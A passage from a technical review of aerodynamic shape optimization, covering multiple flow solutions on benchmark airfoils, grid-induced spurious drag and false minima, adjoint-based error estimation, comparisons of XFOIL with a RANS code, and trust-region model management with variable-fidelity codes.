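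For airfoil 7, the downward jump came at about Mach 0.8494 and happened in two stages. For a tiny interval, the upper side still had one pocket while the lower side already had two, even though the airfoil is symmetric and was at zero angle of attack. *Stability of Inviscid Flow over Airfoils Admitting Multiple Numerical Solutions* similarly reports both symmetric and asymmetric flows around symmetric airfoils.

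Destarac and colleagues cite a physical explanation for the abruptness. The rear boundary of a supersonic pocket is a shock with subsonic air behind it, so it cannot touch the front boundary of another pocket. A single pocket therefore cannot split gradually into two, and the flow has to jump from one pocket to two. Airfoil 5, from Boeing, had no jump because its second pocket grew from nothing, separately, behind the first.

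At a typical cruising altitude, the margin between Mach 0.85 and the jump in drag is less than 0.2 metres per second, and no airliner holds its speed that precisely. The drag roughly doubles or triples at once, whereas shock-free flow usually breaks down gradually, with a weak shock that appears and strengthens as the speed changes.

Codes other than elsA have also produced more than one flow. Another team found similar behaviour for one of the airfoils with a different code, and Anderson and colleagues found a second solution, with about twice the drag, near their final design. In *Numerical simulations of transonic flows with non-unique solutions*, Chuen and Hafez (2021) reproduced non-unique solutions with simple schemes for the Euler equations and with the established code OVERFLOW.

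It is harder to say whether real air would behave the same way. Destarac and colleagues cite work in which multiple solutions persisted in unsteady viscous flow on airfoils similar to the benchmark shapes. In *Multiple Solutions of Transonic Flow over NACA0012 Airfoil*, Xiong studied the unmodified NACA 0012 and found that buffet appears in a narrow range of Mach numbers where potential codes predict several solutions. When Xiong added the computed boundary-layer displacement thickness to the airfoil's shape, the Euler equations had several solutions for the thickened shape. This suggests that a real airfoil may buffet in conditions where an inviscid code can converge to either of two steady flows.

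The duplicate solutions can also disrupt the optimizer. The same design variables can give two values of drag, so a step that reduces the drag of the current solution may appear to double it if the code converges to the other solution. This did not spoil the submitted results, because every team's search ended at the low-drag solution.

### Final figures on three grids

Destarac and colleagues changed their procedure to use the hysteresis. For each airfoil they ran 2,000 iterations at Mach 0.8505, 2,000 at 0.85025 and 5,000 at 0.85. These runs approached Mach 0.85 from above and ended in the lower-drag flow for all six airfoils that had two kinds of flow. The table gives the drag in counts.

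| Airfoil | Design variables | 256 × 256 cells | 512 × 512 cells | 1,024 × 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACA 0012 | – | 473.3 | 471.6 | 471.2 |
| 1 (ONERA) | 96, then 127 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 36.7 |
| 2 (McGill) | 16 | 69.0 | 40.6 | 31.8 |
| 3 (Toronto) | 18 | 54.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| 4 (Bristol) | 8, then 15 | 106.3 | 89.8 | 86.1 |
| 5 (Boeing) | 799 | 99.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| 6 (NASA and Stanford) | 7, 15, then 31 | 84.9 | 55.1 | 44.7 |
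| 7 (ONERA) | 96 | 52.3 | 32.5 | 27.9 |

The procedure was fair to the designers, whose task was to find the lowest drag at one condition, but it deliberately selects the flow solution with lower drag. On the finest grid in the table, it gave 31.8 drag counts for Airfoil 2, while the ordinary procedure had given about 90 with the same code and grid. A reader who saw only the final figures would not learn that the airfoil has another flow solution with nearly three times as much drag.

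More design variables did not always produce a better airfoil. McGill's 16 variables gave far less drag than Boeing's 799, though Boeing's airfoil is the only one without a jump. Destarac and colleagues suspect that achieving very low drag at one transonic condition causes instability at nearby conditions. Seven airfoils are too few to settle this, especially since airfoil 4 has both high drag and a jump. The teams also used different optimizers and different kinds of variables. *Impact of Shape Parameterisation on Aerodynamic Optimisation of Benchmark Problem*, by Masters, Poole and colleagues, examines how the choice of variables affects the result.

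### Spurious drag at the blunt noses

Refining the grid lowered the drag of the NACA 0012 by 2.1 counts and the drag of airfoil 6 by 40.2 counts. Most of this difference is spurious drag at the leading edge. Pressure changes more abruptly around a blunt nose than around an ordinary one, and coarse cells represent abrupt changes poorly. Airfoil 6 is much blunter than airfoil 3, whose drag fell by only 11.6 counts.

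ONERA had chosen grids on which this error should shrink with the square of the number of cells in each direction:

D(n) = D* + k/n²,

where D* is the drag on an infinitely fine grid and k depends on the airfoil. Each doubling of n then removes three quarters of the remaining error, so D* is D(1,024) minus a third of the last drop. For airfoil 6 this gives 44.7 − 10.4/3, or about 41.2 counts. Anderson and colleagues had obtained 41.3 with a different code and a different kind of grid. The close agreement may be partly luck. If the error had followed the formula, the last drop would have been a quarter of the one before, but it was about a third. Allowing for this gives about 39 counts. Destarac and colleagues did not publish extrapolated values because some airfoils followed the formula so imperfectly.

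Unlike most errors in the earlier cases, this one penalized the shapes that the optimizers produced. A coarse grid gives a blunt nose spurious drag that an exact solution of the Euler equations would not include. The optimizers still produced blunt noses because these shapes reduced wave drag by more than the grid error added.

The error could still mislead a search, because it differs from one airfoil to another. The computed drag of airfoil 3 is 15.0 counts lower than that of airfoil 2 on the coarsest grid, but 10.6 counts higher on the finest. An optimizer choosing between these two on the coarsest grid would pick the wrong one, even though the code overstates the drag of both.

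The grid must also change as the airfoil improves. Anderson and colleagues needed 26,000 cells to compute half the flow around the NACA 0012 to within 0.1 drag counts, and 61,000 cells for an error of about 0.35 counts on the optimized airfoil. The optimized airfoil was also more sensitive to the distance to the outer edge of the grid. An edge 24 chords away gave the original airfoil's drag to within 2 counts, but an edge much nearer than 96 chords could produce the second, high-drag flow around the optimized one.

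### Small gains in induced drag

Spurious drag is a greater difficulty when the possible improvement is small. Another benchmark in the series asks for the twist along a straight, untapered wing that minimizes drag at Mach 0.5 and a lift coefficient of 0.375. There is almost no shock, so nearly all the true drag is induced drag. Its theoretical minimum is

C_D = C_L²/(πeA),

where A = 6 is the aspect ratio and the efficiency e is at most 1 for a practically flat wing. This gives 74.6 counts, and the untwisted wing already had about 77.

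The maximum possible gain is therefore about as large as the spurious drag of the plain NACA 0012 on ONERA's coarsest grid. Numerical dissipation alone can add that much drag, and it also weakens the trailing vortices that cause induced drag. If either effect changes with the twist, an optimizer may reduce the numerical error and leave the induced drag unchanged.

Anderson and colleagues used about 5 million cells at first and 10 to 15 million later. When they switched to the finer grid, the computed drag jumped, although the wing had not changed. In a final high-resolution comparison, drag fell from 77.2 to 76.1 counts and e rose from 0.972 to 0.987, with an estimated error of 0.003 in each value of e. That error corresponds to about a quarter of a count of drag, so the 1.1-count reduction is probably real.

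### Minima that exist only on the grid

In the benchmark the grid distorted the ranking of real shapes. A grid can also create an optimum where the exact equations have none. Burkardt, Gunzburger and Peterson (2002), in *Insensitive functionals, inconsistent gradients, spurious minima, and regularized functionals in flow optimization*, demonstrated this on a slow viscous flow through a channel with a bump on its lower wall. They chose a bump, computed the flow past it, and asked an optimizer to recover the bump from the flow. Three variables set its shape and a fourth set the inflow. The objective was

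J = ∫ (u − û)² dy,

where u is the computed horizontal speed along a line across the channel and û is the target speed. The correct bump has the coefficients 0.375, 0.5 and 0.375, and gives J = 0.

They first placed the line far downstream. The optimizer reduced J from 0.4 to 0.000000003 and returned a channel with no bump. At this low Reynolds number the flow settles back to the same profile whatever the shape of the bump, so the objective contained almost no information about that shape. The problem was badly posed, and moving the line to the back of the bump corrected it.

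The second difficulty was an inexact gradient. Burkardt and colleagues differentiated the exact flow equations and then solved the resulting equations on the grid, which only approximates the gradient of the J that the code computes. After 33 steps the optimizer stopped at a point that was not a minimum. Along part of a line through the design space, J increased while its computed slope was negative.

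A short calculation shows when this can happen. Let g be the exact gradient of the computed objective and g + e the one the optimizer uses. A small step against g + e changes the objective in proportion to −g·(g + e), and

g·(g + e) ≥ |g| (|g| − |e|).

The step is sure to lead downhill as long as the error is smaller than the gradient. Since the gradient g approaches zero at a minimum, it generally has to be computed more accurately as the search proceeds. *Inexact Adjoint Gradients and Directional Tolerances for Full-Potential Airfoil Optimization* combines estimates of this error with an optimizer designed to tolerate it.

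Burkardt and colleagues then calculated the gradient by finite differences, which agree with the computed objective. This time the optimizer converged, with a gradient close to zero and J = 0.0000003, but to an irregular bump with coefficients 0.141, 0.539 and 0.060. The grid had created this minimum, and the accurate gradient led the optimizer to it.

Refining the grid showed that the minimum was false. As the grid spacing fell from 0.25 to 0.167 and then 0.125, the first coefficient went from 0.14 to −1.46 and then −1.91, whereas at a true minimum it should settle toward a fixed value. The coarsest of these grids was already fine enough to compute the flow accurately, so an engineer who had checked only the flow would have seen no reason to refine it.

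Their remedy was to add a penalty on the slope of the bump:

J + (ε/2) ∫ (dy/dx)² dx.

With ε = 0.0002 the false minimum seemed to disappear, but the penalty also shifted the true minimum slightly. So they ran the optimizer with the penalty, then removed the penalty and restarted from the result. The second run found 0.3735, 0.5001 and 0.3747. The method needs a suitable ε, because at ε = 1 the optimizer flattened the bump almost completely, and when ε was very small the false minimum returned. It also relies on the right shape being smooth, which a designer looking for unconventional airfoils may not want to assume.

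An even simpler example comes from Chen and Fidkowski (2019), in *Output-based mesh adaptation for multifidelity PDE-constrained optimization*. A quantity u rises from 0 to 1 along a line of length 1 while a current carries it and diffusion spreads it. The design variable is the Péclet number P, the strength of the current relative to diffusion, and the goal is the steepest slope at x = 0.76. The exact slope is

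P e^(0.76P) / (e^P − 1),

which has a single maximum of 1.56 at P = 3.81. On a uniform grid of eight elements, a search that started at P = 40 stopped at 44.6, where the computed slope was 0.50. The formula gives 0.001 there. At high P, u changes only in a thin layer near x = 1, which is too thin for the elements to represent. The numerical solution oscillated instead, and the optimizer selected the value of P at which a ripple was steep at x = 0.76. From P = 20 it found 3.65, close to the right answer. With a grid of the same size but better placed elements, it found 3.81 from both starting points.

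### Estimating the error with an adjoint

To place grid cells well, an engineer has to know which errors affect the drag. The adjoint that supplies the gradient can also supply this information. Let u_H be the flow computed on the current grid and u_h the flow on a finer one. The error in the objective J is, to first order,

J(u_H) − J(u_h) ≈ J_u (u_H − u_h).

The adjoint ψ satisfies ψᵀR_u = J_u, where R denotes the flow equations. Substituting this gives ψᵀR_u (u_H − u_h), which is approximately ψᵀ[R_h(u_H) − R_h(u_h)]. Since u_h solves the equations on the finer grid, R_h(u_h) = 0 and

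error in J ≈ ψᵀ R_h(u_H).

The program transfers the current flow to the finer grid, calculates how far that flow is from satisfying the equations in each cell, multiplies each discrepancy by its effect on drag, and adds up the products. It needs the adjoint on the finer grid, or an approximation to it, but does not have to solve for the flow there.

The sum also shows which cells to refine. Suppose one cell has a discrepancy of 0.1 and an adjoint value of 0.001, and another has a discrepancy of 0.001 and an adjoint value of 2. The second contributes 20 times as much to the error, even though its equations are more nearly satisfied. In a fully supersonic flow, errors behind the airfoil have no effect on its drag, so a program guided by the adjoint leaves the cells there coarse.

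When the airfoil must produce a given lift, an error in lift also affects the drag. If the grid overstates the lift, the optimizer sets too small an angle of attack, and on a better grid the airfoil needs a larger angle and has more drag. The combined error is

e_D − s e_L,

where e_D and e_L are the errors in drag and lift (computed minus true) and s is the drag that the optimized airfoil incurs per unit of extra lift. The optimizer already calculates s as the multiplier of the lift constraint.

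### Refining the grid during the search

Engineers usually check the grid on the starting airfoil and perhaps again on the final one. The thesis *Enabling Automated, Reliable and Efficient Aerodynamic Shape Optimization With Output-Based Adapted Meshes* points out that this leaves the shapes in between unchecked. If a check at the end shows that the drag figure is wrong, the engineers still don't have the better airfoil that the search would have found on a good grid.

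In *Airfoil Shape Optimization Using Output-Based Adapted Meshes*, Chen and Fidkowski (2017) used the error estimate during the search. Their program starts on a coarse grid and optimizes until the improvements are smaller than the estimated error, because any further gain on that grid could come entirely from numerical error. It then refines the cells that contribute most to the error and continues optimizing.

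In one test, Chen and Fidkowski minimized the drag of an airfoil in laminar flow at Mach 0.5, a Reynolds number of 5,000 and a lift coefficient of 0.1. They compared a fixed grid, fine enough for the starting airfoil, with grids that the program refined for drag alone or for drag and lift together. The paper of 2019 gives the results, here in drag counts:

| Grid | Estimated error from drag | Estimated error from lift | Total | Difference from a more accurate solution | Relative computing time |
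|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.35 | 1.46 | 2.80 | 2.01 | 1.00 |
| Refined for drag | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| Refined for drag and lift | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 2.56 |

Only the last method met the target error of 1 count. On the fixed grid, the error grew as the shape changed, and the search ended at a visibly different airfoil. The estimates were close to the differences that Chen and Fidkowski found when they repeated the optimization with a more accurate scheme.

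All three airfoils had between 551 and 552 counts of drag according to the more accurate solutions, so using two and a half times the computing time reduced drag by only a fraction of a count. With the extra computing, the designers also learned how far they could trust the drag figure. At a lift coefficient of 0.02, closer to the starting condition, all three methods in the 2017 study produced almost the same airfoil.

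Grid errors matter more when there are shocks. Chen and Fidkowski also optimized an airfoil in inviscid flow at Mach 0.8 and cut its drag from 233 counts to 12. Most of the reduction happened on the coarsest grid, and optimization on the later, finer grids mainly dealt with what remained of the shock. The dissertation *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization with Discretization Error Control*, from the German aerospace center DLR, also reports that the optimized shapes performed better as the flow solutions became more accurate.

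### Shocks that return on a finer grid

Coppeans, Fidkowski and Martins (2025), in *Monolithic p-Adaptive High-Order Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, give the clearest measurements of how much an optimizer can gain from grid error. They used a RANS code to minimize the drag of the RAE 2822 at Mach 0.734 and a lift coefficient of 0.824, with 20 shape variables and limits on the area and the pitching moment. Their code approximates the flow in each cell by a polynomial, so they could change its accuracy by changing the polynomial's order without changing the cells. They then recomputed each airfoil's drag with third-order polynomials on a finer grid.

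| Order of the polynomials | Drag during the optimization (counts) | Drag recomputed on the finer grid (counts) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147.5 | 111.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 106.7 | 105.3 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 104.3 | 104.1 | 39.9 |
| Adapted, 1 to 3 | 104.6 | 104.1 | 20.8 |

The first optimized airfoil had no shock on the grid used for the optimization, but two weak shocks appeared on its upper surface on the finer grid. The optimizer had found a shape whose shocks were smeared out by numerical dissipation, rather than a shape without shocks. With a second code, which used a more conventional scheme, a shock also reappeared, and it was stronger when the optimization had used a coarser grid.

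Dissipation in the low-order code added drag to every airfoil, but it also hid the wave drag of those with weak shocks, which favoured them in the search. The search therefore produced an airfoil with 7.5 counts more drag than the best one. The code also overstated this airfoil's drag by 36 counts, and the figure fell from 147.5 to 111.6 when Coppeans and colleagues recomputed it. A designer who saw the same drop on a finer grid could easily have taken it as good news.

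In a second test, without shocks, the coarse grid did little harm. Coppeans and colleagues optimized the NACA 0012 at Mach 0.5 and a lift coefficient of 1.0. The airfoil optimized with the conventional code on 4,560 cells had a computed drag of 153.3 counts on that grid and 138.8 on a fine grid. The airfoil optimized on the finest grid, with 291,840 cells, had 137.6 counts, only 1.2 fewer. The coarse optimization took 90 seconds and the fine one more than 14 hours. The coarse grid's error was large but nearly the same for all good shapes, so it barely affected which shape the optimizer chose.

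The adapted run in the table starts with first-order polynomials everywhere. Its rule is that the estimated error may be large only while the optimizer is far from finished:

(estimated error)/(target error) ≤ the larger of τ/(10τ*) and 1,

where τ measures how far the gradient is from zero, after allowing for the constraints, and τ* is the value at which the optimizer stops. With a target of 0.5 counts, an error of 50 counts is acceptable while τ is 1,000 times τ*. Once τ has fallen to 10 times τ*, the error must be within the target. When the rule fails, the program raises the order in the 12.5 percent of cells that contribute most to the error and lowers it in the 2.5 percent that contribute least.

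During the run, the program raised the accuracy, and a shock then appeared that the optimizer had to smooth out. The optimizer had evidently been heading for a false optimum. The run reached practically the same drag as the third-order run in about half the time. It took nearly three times as long as the second-order run, or 13 hours more, and its airfoil had only about one count less drag.

Later work extends these methods. *Variable-fidelity Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization with Output-based Adapted Meshes* (Chen and Fidkowski, 2020) applies the error estimates to optimization at several operating points. *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization with Curved Mesh Adaptation* (Coppeans, Fidkowski and Martins, 2025) adapts the cells themselves, which must be curved to follow the airfoil accurately.

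### Errors outside the estimate

The error formula uses a linear approximation, so it works only if the current flow is close to the one on the finer grid. Chen and Fidkowski warn that it can be inaccurate on very coarse grids, where the adjoint is unreliable, and in strongly nonlinear problems. They suggest a safety factor, which helps if the estimate is somewhat too small but not if the finer grid leads to a different kind of flow. For airfoil 2, the change from one supersonic pocket to two roughly tripled the drag on the finest grid, and no calculation based on small changes around the first flow would predict the second.

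Anderson and colleagues estimated an error of about 0.35 counts for airfoil 6. The estimate covered the effect of cell size within a grid whose outer edge was fixed, so it missed any error from placing that edge too close to the airfoil. They propose rechecking that distance periodically as the airfoil changes. The estimate also compares one solution of the Euler equations with a better solution of the same equations, so it could not show whether the boundary layer of a real airfoil would separate at the steep tail.

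## Airfoils optimized with one code and checked with another

Engineers recompute the finished shape with a code that solves different equations to look for errors that a finer grid cannot remove. Srokowski and colleagues did this with their transport wing in 1981. If two codes disagree, engineers tend to trust the one that needs more computation, although the other can be more accurate on airfoils with long stretches of laminar flow.

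### XFOIL and a RANS code on the same problem

*To CFD or Not to CFD?* (Adler, Gray and Martins, 2022) compares XFOIL with ADflow, a RANS code, using more than 500 optimizations. In the title, CFD (computational fluid dynamics) means grid-based codes such as ADflow.

XFOIL predicts transition but cannot represent shocks, because its compressibility correction holds only while the flow is subsonic everywhere. ADflow can represent shocks, but in this study it treated the boundary layer as turbulent from the leading edge. Adler and colleagues note that RANS codes with transition prediction often need tuning, generally take more computation and are not widely available.

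Adler and colleagues used each code to minimize drag at a single operating point with a lift coefficient of 0.5. The optimizer could change eight shape coefficients and the angle of attack. The airfoil had to keep at least 85 percent of the area and nose radius of the NACA 0012, and at least 25 percent of its thickness at every position. They knew that such airfoils would perform poorly at other conditions, but accepted this because using several operating points would have made it harder to tell which code suits which condition.

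### Airfoils shaped for laminar flow

In the first series, the Mach number was 0.3 and the Reynolds number ranged from 400,000, typical of model aircraft, to 100 million, typical of ship propellers. Adler and colleagues computed the drag of all the finished airfoils in XFOIL, after adjusting the angle of attack to restore the lift. The airfoils optimized with XFOIL consistently had 20 to 25 counts less drag than those optimized with ADflow. At Reynolds numbers of 5 to 10 million, this was a reduction of about 30 percent.

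The sign of this difference is no evidence in favour of XFOIL. Let f(D) be the drag that XFOIL computes for airfoil D, and let X and A be the airfoils optimized with XFOIL and ADflow. Both satisfy the same constraints, so if the search for X succeeded,

f(X) ≤ f(A),

however wrong XFOIL may be. The size of the difference and the shapes of the airfoils are more informative.

Adler and colleagues also optimized a third set of airfoils with a version of XFOIL that makes the boundary layer turbulent from the leading edge. At most Reynolds numbers, these airfoils resembled the ones optimized with ADflow in shape and drag. The difference between the first two sets must therefore come mainly from transition, and hardly at all from the panel method, the grid or the turbulence model. When the flow was turbulent and free of shocks, ADflow's extra computation made little difference to the results.

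At Reynolds numbers up to about 1 million, the airfoils optimized with XFOIL easily kept the whole boundary layer laminar. The pressure was nearly constant over much of their upper surface, which protected the laminar layer from separation. The airfoils optimized with ADflow had a steeper pressure rise, which a turbulent layer can tolerate. When XFOIL analyzed them, that rise triggered transition and added drag.

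At higher Reynolds numbers, transition tends to move forward. To delay it, the optimizer using XFOIL made the airfoil thicker and moved its thickest point back, so that the air accelerated over more of the surface. Most of these airfoils became so thick that the limit on area no longer had any effect.

A very thick airfoil with its thickest point far back leaves the air little distance to slow down. Adler and colleagues expect that above a Reynolds number of 10 million, the flow on these shapes would separate and cause drag that XFOIL would not capture. They therefore recommend modelling transition mainly up to 10 million, although XFOIL computed a similar saving at higher Reynolds numbers. They based this limit on their judgement of the shapes, since they compared the drag in this series using only XFOIL. A RANS computation of the thick airfoils would test the limit.

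The saving at lower Reynolds numbers also depends on how clean and smooth the wing is. If dirt or roughness makes the boundary layer turbulent near the nose, ADflow's assumption is more accurate, and the airfoils optimized with XFOIL lose much of their benefit.

### Airfoils with shocks that XFOIL cannot compute

In the second series, the Reynolds number was 10 million and the Mach number ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. This time, Adler and colleagues computed the drag of every airfoil with both codes.

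According to ADflow, the airfoils optimized with XFOIL had increasingly more drag than those optimized with ADflow above Mach 0.65. Strong shocks formed on them, and at Mach 0.8 they had more than four times the drag of the airfoil optimized with ADflow, which was still free of shocks. The optimizer had produced similar airfoils at all Mach numbers with XFOIL because XFOIL's results did not favor a different shape as the speed increased.

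Sweep is another reason not to use XFOIL at these speeds. Wings for flight above Mach 0.65 are usually swept, and the boundary layer on a swept wing often becomes turbulent through the crosswise instability that XFOIL leaves out. This is especially likely where the pressure falls strongly along the surface. The optimizer had created such a pressure drop to suppress the only kind of transition that XFOIL predicts.

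The table summarizes which code produced the more useful airfoils.

| Condition | Preferable code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds number below 5 million, no shocks | XFOIL | Avoids separation of the laminar layer |
| Reynolds number of 5 to 10 million, Mach number up to 0.65 | XFOIL | Delays transition; about 30% less drag according to XFOIL |
| Reynolds number above 10 million | ADflow | XFOIL's airfoils become impractically thick |
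| Mach number above 0.65 | ADflow | XFOIL's airfoils have strong shocks |

These results show that a second code, even a more computationally intensive one, is useful for checking a particular feature only if it models that feature at least as well as the first. Suppose a designer optimizes a sailplane airfoil with XFOIL and recomputes it with a fully turbulent RANS code. The RANS code will give a higher drag for any airfoil with laminar flow, so the increase does not show whether the optimizer exploited an error. The same recomputation is a good test for shocks, and it may also reveal separation that XFOIL missed.

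Adler and colleagues also found false minima in XFOIL. Two searches started from the same airfoil, one at an angle of attack of 4 degrees and the other at 5, and converged to different shapes. They computed the drag along a straight line between the two shapes in the design space and found a regular series of dips, each less than a drag count deep. Every dip corresponded to the transition point moving across one panel. A gradient method can stop in any of these dips, so two optimized airfoils may differ for no aerodynamic reason. Adler and colleagues used 284 panels, the most XFOIL allowed, which made the dips narrower. They also started most XFOIL searches from ADflow's airfoil.

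### How much of the gain survives

Optimizing with a fast code sometimes achieves most of the available improvement even though the code predicts drag poorly. *A Low-Fidelity Method for Aerofoil Shape Optimisation for Curvilinear Blade Kinematics* (2026) gives an example from a cyclorotor, a rotor whose blades circle a shaft and stay parallel to it, like those of a paddle wheel. The low-fidelity method found a blade section in about two minutes, whereas an earlier search with unsteady RANS had taken about a month.

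When both rotors were recomputed with unsteady RANS, the section optimized with the faster code raised the figure of merit, a measure of how efficiently a rotor turns power into thrust, by 51 percent, compared with 67 percent for the section optimized with unsteady RANS. The faster search thus achieved about three quarters of the gain in roughly a twenty-thousandth of the time. Its section drooped more at the trailing edge, which produced more thrust but also needed more torque. The comparison somewhat favours the other section, because unsteady RANS was also used to select it.

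A designer choosing among several candidates mainly needs the second code to rank them in the same order. In the multipoint drag problem of Fazliani and colleagues, the best airfoils from five optimizers ranked the same in XFOIL as in NeuralFoil. This is only mildly reassuring, because NeuralFoil was trained on XFOIL's results and omits the same effects.

Other studies do not check their results with a second code. *Airfoil optimization using Design-by-Morphing with minimized design-space dimensionality* (2025) used XFOIL alone to look for airfoils that combined a high lift-to-drag ratio with a wide stall margin. One result was a sharp, spear-like profile with a lift-to-drag ratio of only 10 but a stall margin of 35.5 degrees. The paper describes this shape as presumably unrealistic and attributes it to XFOIL's simplifications, but leaves RANS computations to future work. XFOIL is least reliable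 near stall, and the stall-margin objective depends on its predictions there.

### Model management

Running the slower code during the search, not only at the end, can keep the optimizer from reaching a bad airfoil. Engineers had long mixed fast and slow codes this way, mostly by intuition. In the 1990s Natalia Alexandrov of NASA Langley and her colleagues developed model management, a systematic procedure with a proof of convergence.

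Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000), in *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, describe the version that uses gradients. Let f_hi(x) be the drag from the expensive code for design x, and f_lo(x) the drag from the cheap one. Their ratio is

β(x) = f_hi(x)/f_lo(x).

Computing β everywhere would require the expensive code everywhere. The method computes it only at the current design x_c, together with its gradient, and extends it in a straight line:

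β_c(x) = β(x_c) + ∇β(x_c)·(x − x_c).

The optimizer then works with the corrected drag

a(x) = β_c(x) f_lo(x).

At the current design x_c, the corrected low-fidelity code gives the same drag as the high-fidelity code, f_hi. The gradient of the corrected drag there is f_lo∇β + β∇f_lo, which by the product rule is the gradient of βf_lo, and so of f_hi. The two drag functions therefore also have the same slope in every direction at x_c, but they can differ further away.

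For this reason, the optimizer may move only within a trust region, a neighbourhood of x_c of size Δ. Each round has four steps:

1. Run both codes at x_c, compute both gradients and construct the corrected drag a(x).
2. Find the change s that minimizes a(x_c + s) within the trust region, using only the cheap code.
3. Run the expensive code at the new design and compare the actual reduction in drag with the predicted one:

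   ρ = [f_hi(x_c) − f_hi(x_c + s)] / [f_hi(x_c) − a(x_c + s)].

4. Accept the new design if the expensive code gives it less drag than the old one. Otherwise keep x_c. Shrink the trust region if ρ is small, double it if ρ is close to 1 or greater, and leave it alone in between.

Suppose there is one design variable x, currently 0, and the optimizer may change it by at most 1. The expensive code gives 200 counts of drag and a slope of −20 counts per unit. The cheap code gives f_lo = 100 + 10x, so it has half the drag and a slope in the wrong direction. The ratio at the current design is 2, and the quotient rule gives its slope:

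β′ = (−20 × 100 − 200 × 10)/100² = −0.4.

The corrected drag is a(x) = (2 − 0.4x)(100 + 10x). An optimizer using the faster code without the correction would reduce x. With the correction, it increases x to the limit of 1, where a = 1.6 × 110 = 176 counts, a predicted reduction of 24 counts.

If the high-fidelity code then gives 182 counts at x = 1, the actual reduction is 18 and ρ = 18/24 = 0.75. The optimizer accepts the step and keeps the trust region the same size. If the high-fidelity code gives 203 counts, ρ is −3/24, or about −0.13. The optimizer rejects the step and tries a smaller one.

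The second outcome occurs when the optimizer exploits an error in the fast code. The predicted reduction is large but the actual one is small or negative, and the procedure detects this after one step. In an ordinary optimization, the optimizer could take hundreds of steps in the wrong direction before anyone ran the slow code.

The correction divides by f_lo, so the ratio can be enormous and change abruptly when the low-fidelity code computes a drag close to zero, as an inviscid code does for an airfoil without shocks. An additive correction avoids this problem.

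### An inviscid code that pointed the wrong way

Alexandrov and colleagues tested the method on a transonic airfoil with a flap, at Mach 0.75 and a Reynolds number of 9 million. They ran Langley's FUN2D code in two modes. One solved the RANS equations on a grid of 10,449 points and took about 21 minutes per solution. The other solved the Euler equations on a much coarser grid and took about 23 seconds.

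They allowed only two design variables, the angle of attack and the vertical position of the flap, so they could plot the drag over the whole design space. The plots showed that moving towards lower drag in the Euler solutions raised the drag in the RANS solutions. An optimizer that used the Euler code alone would have made the airfoil worse, and a later RANS check would only have confirmed that the drag had increased.

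With the correction at the starting point, the Euler drag trend reversed and matched the RANS trend. The optimizer moved to the right corner of the design space in its first round and found the solution in its second.

| Method | RANS solutions | RANS gradients | Euler solutions | Euler gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANS only | 14 | 13 | – | – | About 12 hours |
| Model management | 3 | 3 | 19 | 9 | About 2.4 hours |

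The drag according to RANS fell from 171 to 148 counts. This shows that the method can use a fast but badly wrong code to find the slower code's answer in a fifth of the time. The lower drag is not a usable design improvement, because the problem did not require any particular lift, and the result is less general because the problem had only two variables. In earlier tests on a wing and an airfoil, the group had solved the Euler equations on a coarse grid as the fast model and a fine grid as the slow one, and the method cut computing time about threefold.

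The gradient was essential here. A simpler correction multiplies the faster code's drag by the constant β(x_c), which makes the two drag values equal at the current design. In the worked example this would give 200 + 20x, whose slope still has the wrong sign. Such a correction helps only if drag already decreases in the same direction in both codes.

### What the convergence proof covers

Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues prove in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* that a search of this kind, started from any design, converges to a stationary point or local optimizer of the slow code's problem. At a stationary point, no small change lowers the drag to first order. The proof does not require the fast code to be accurate. If the fast code is useless except at x_c, the trust region shrinks until the corrected drag behaves like a straight-line approximation,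 and the search becomes an ordinary gradient method that saves no computing time.

The proof does not guarantee that the local optimum is the best one. It also assumes that drag changes smoothly with shape. XFOIL's row of dips violates this assumption, as do the jumps between two flows on the benchmark airfoils ONERA analysed.

*Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) uses a trust region method for equations that describe processes such as heat conduction. Under mild assumptions, if the algorithm stops, the result is a stationary point to within a chosen tolerance. However, according to the paper, the algorithm can keep rejecting candidates forever and never stop.

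### Recent work with several levels of accuracy

Engineers now use "multifidelity optimization" to mean any search that combines models of different accuracy. Gradients from the slower code are often unavailable, so many of these methods do not use them and instead fit a surrogate to the combined results from all the models.

*A Novel Multi-fidelity Surrogate for Efficient Turbine Design Optimization* (2026) reports that low-fidelity results help a surrogate capture the overall trend but can distort the surrogate near the optimum. The search may therefore improve quickly at first but end at a worse design than one that used only high-fidelity results. To counter this, the proposed method combines a surrogate fitted to both kinds of result with one fitted to the high-fidelity results alone. It converged faster and found better designs for a turbine blade and for the cooling layout of a turbine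 endwall.

A model can be made faster without simplifying its equations. In an airfoil test for *MF-SCBO* (2026), a method that combines Bayesian optimization with a trust region, the slower objective covers several operating conditions and the faster objective covers only one. The search still has to evaluate the full set often enough to reject shapes like Drela's one-point airfoils.

Trust regions are also harder to use in robust optimization. When the objective is an average over random conditions, the optimizer can only estimate it from a few samples, so ρ becomes a ratio of two noisy differences and a bad step can look good by chance. *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) adjusts the number of samples during the search, with a minimum that grows with the logarithm of the number of iterations. It also tracks how well each lower-fidelity model correlates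 with the most accurate one. *BISTRO* (2025) likewise adapts trust regions to optimization under uncertainty, using two models and gradients estimated from random samples.

Engineers can also train a correction before the search begins. *Multifidelity Graph Neural Networks for 3D Flow Prediction in Aircraft Design Optimization* (2026) applies this to a blended-wing-body aircraft, in which the wing and fuselage merge. A panel method computes an approximate flow, and a neural network corrects it towards the RANS solution. RANS recomputations of the optimized shapes showed that the combination predicted their aerodynamics more accurately than the panel method alone or a neural network alone. But when the correction is fixed in advance, the high-fidelity code does not test every step of the search, as it does in model management.

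### Errors that two codes share

All of these methods treat the most accurate available model as the truth. If that model has the same error as the faster one, the predicted and actual reductions in drag agree, so ρ is close to 1 and the trust region grows.

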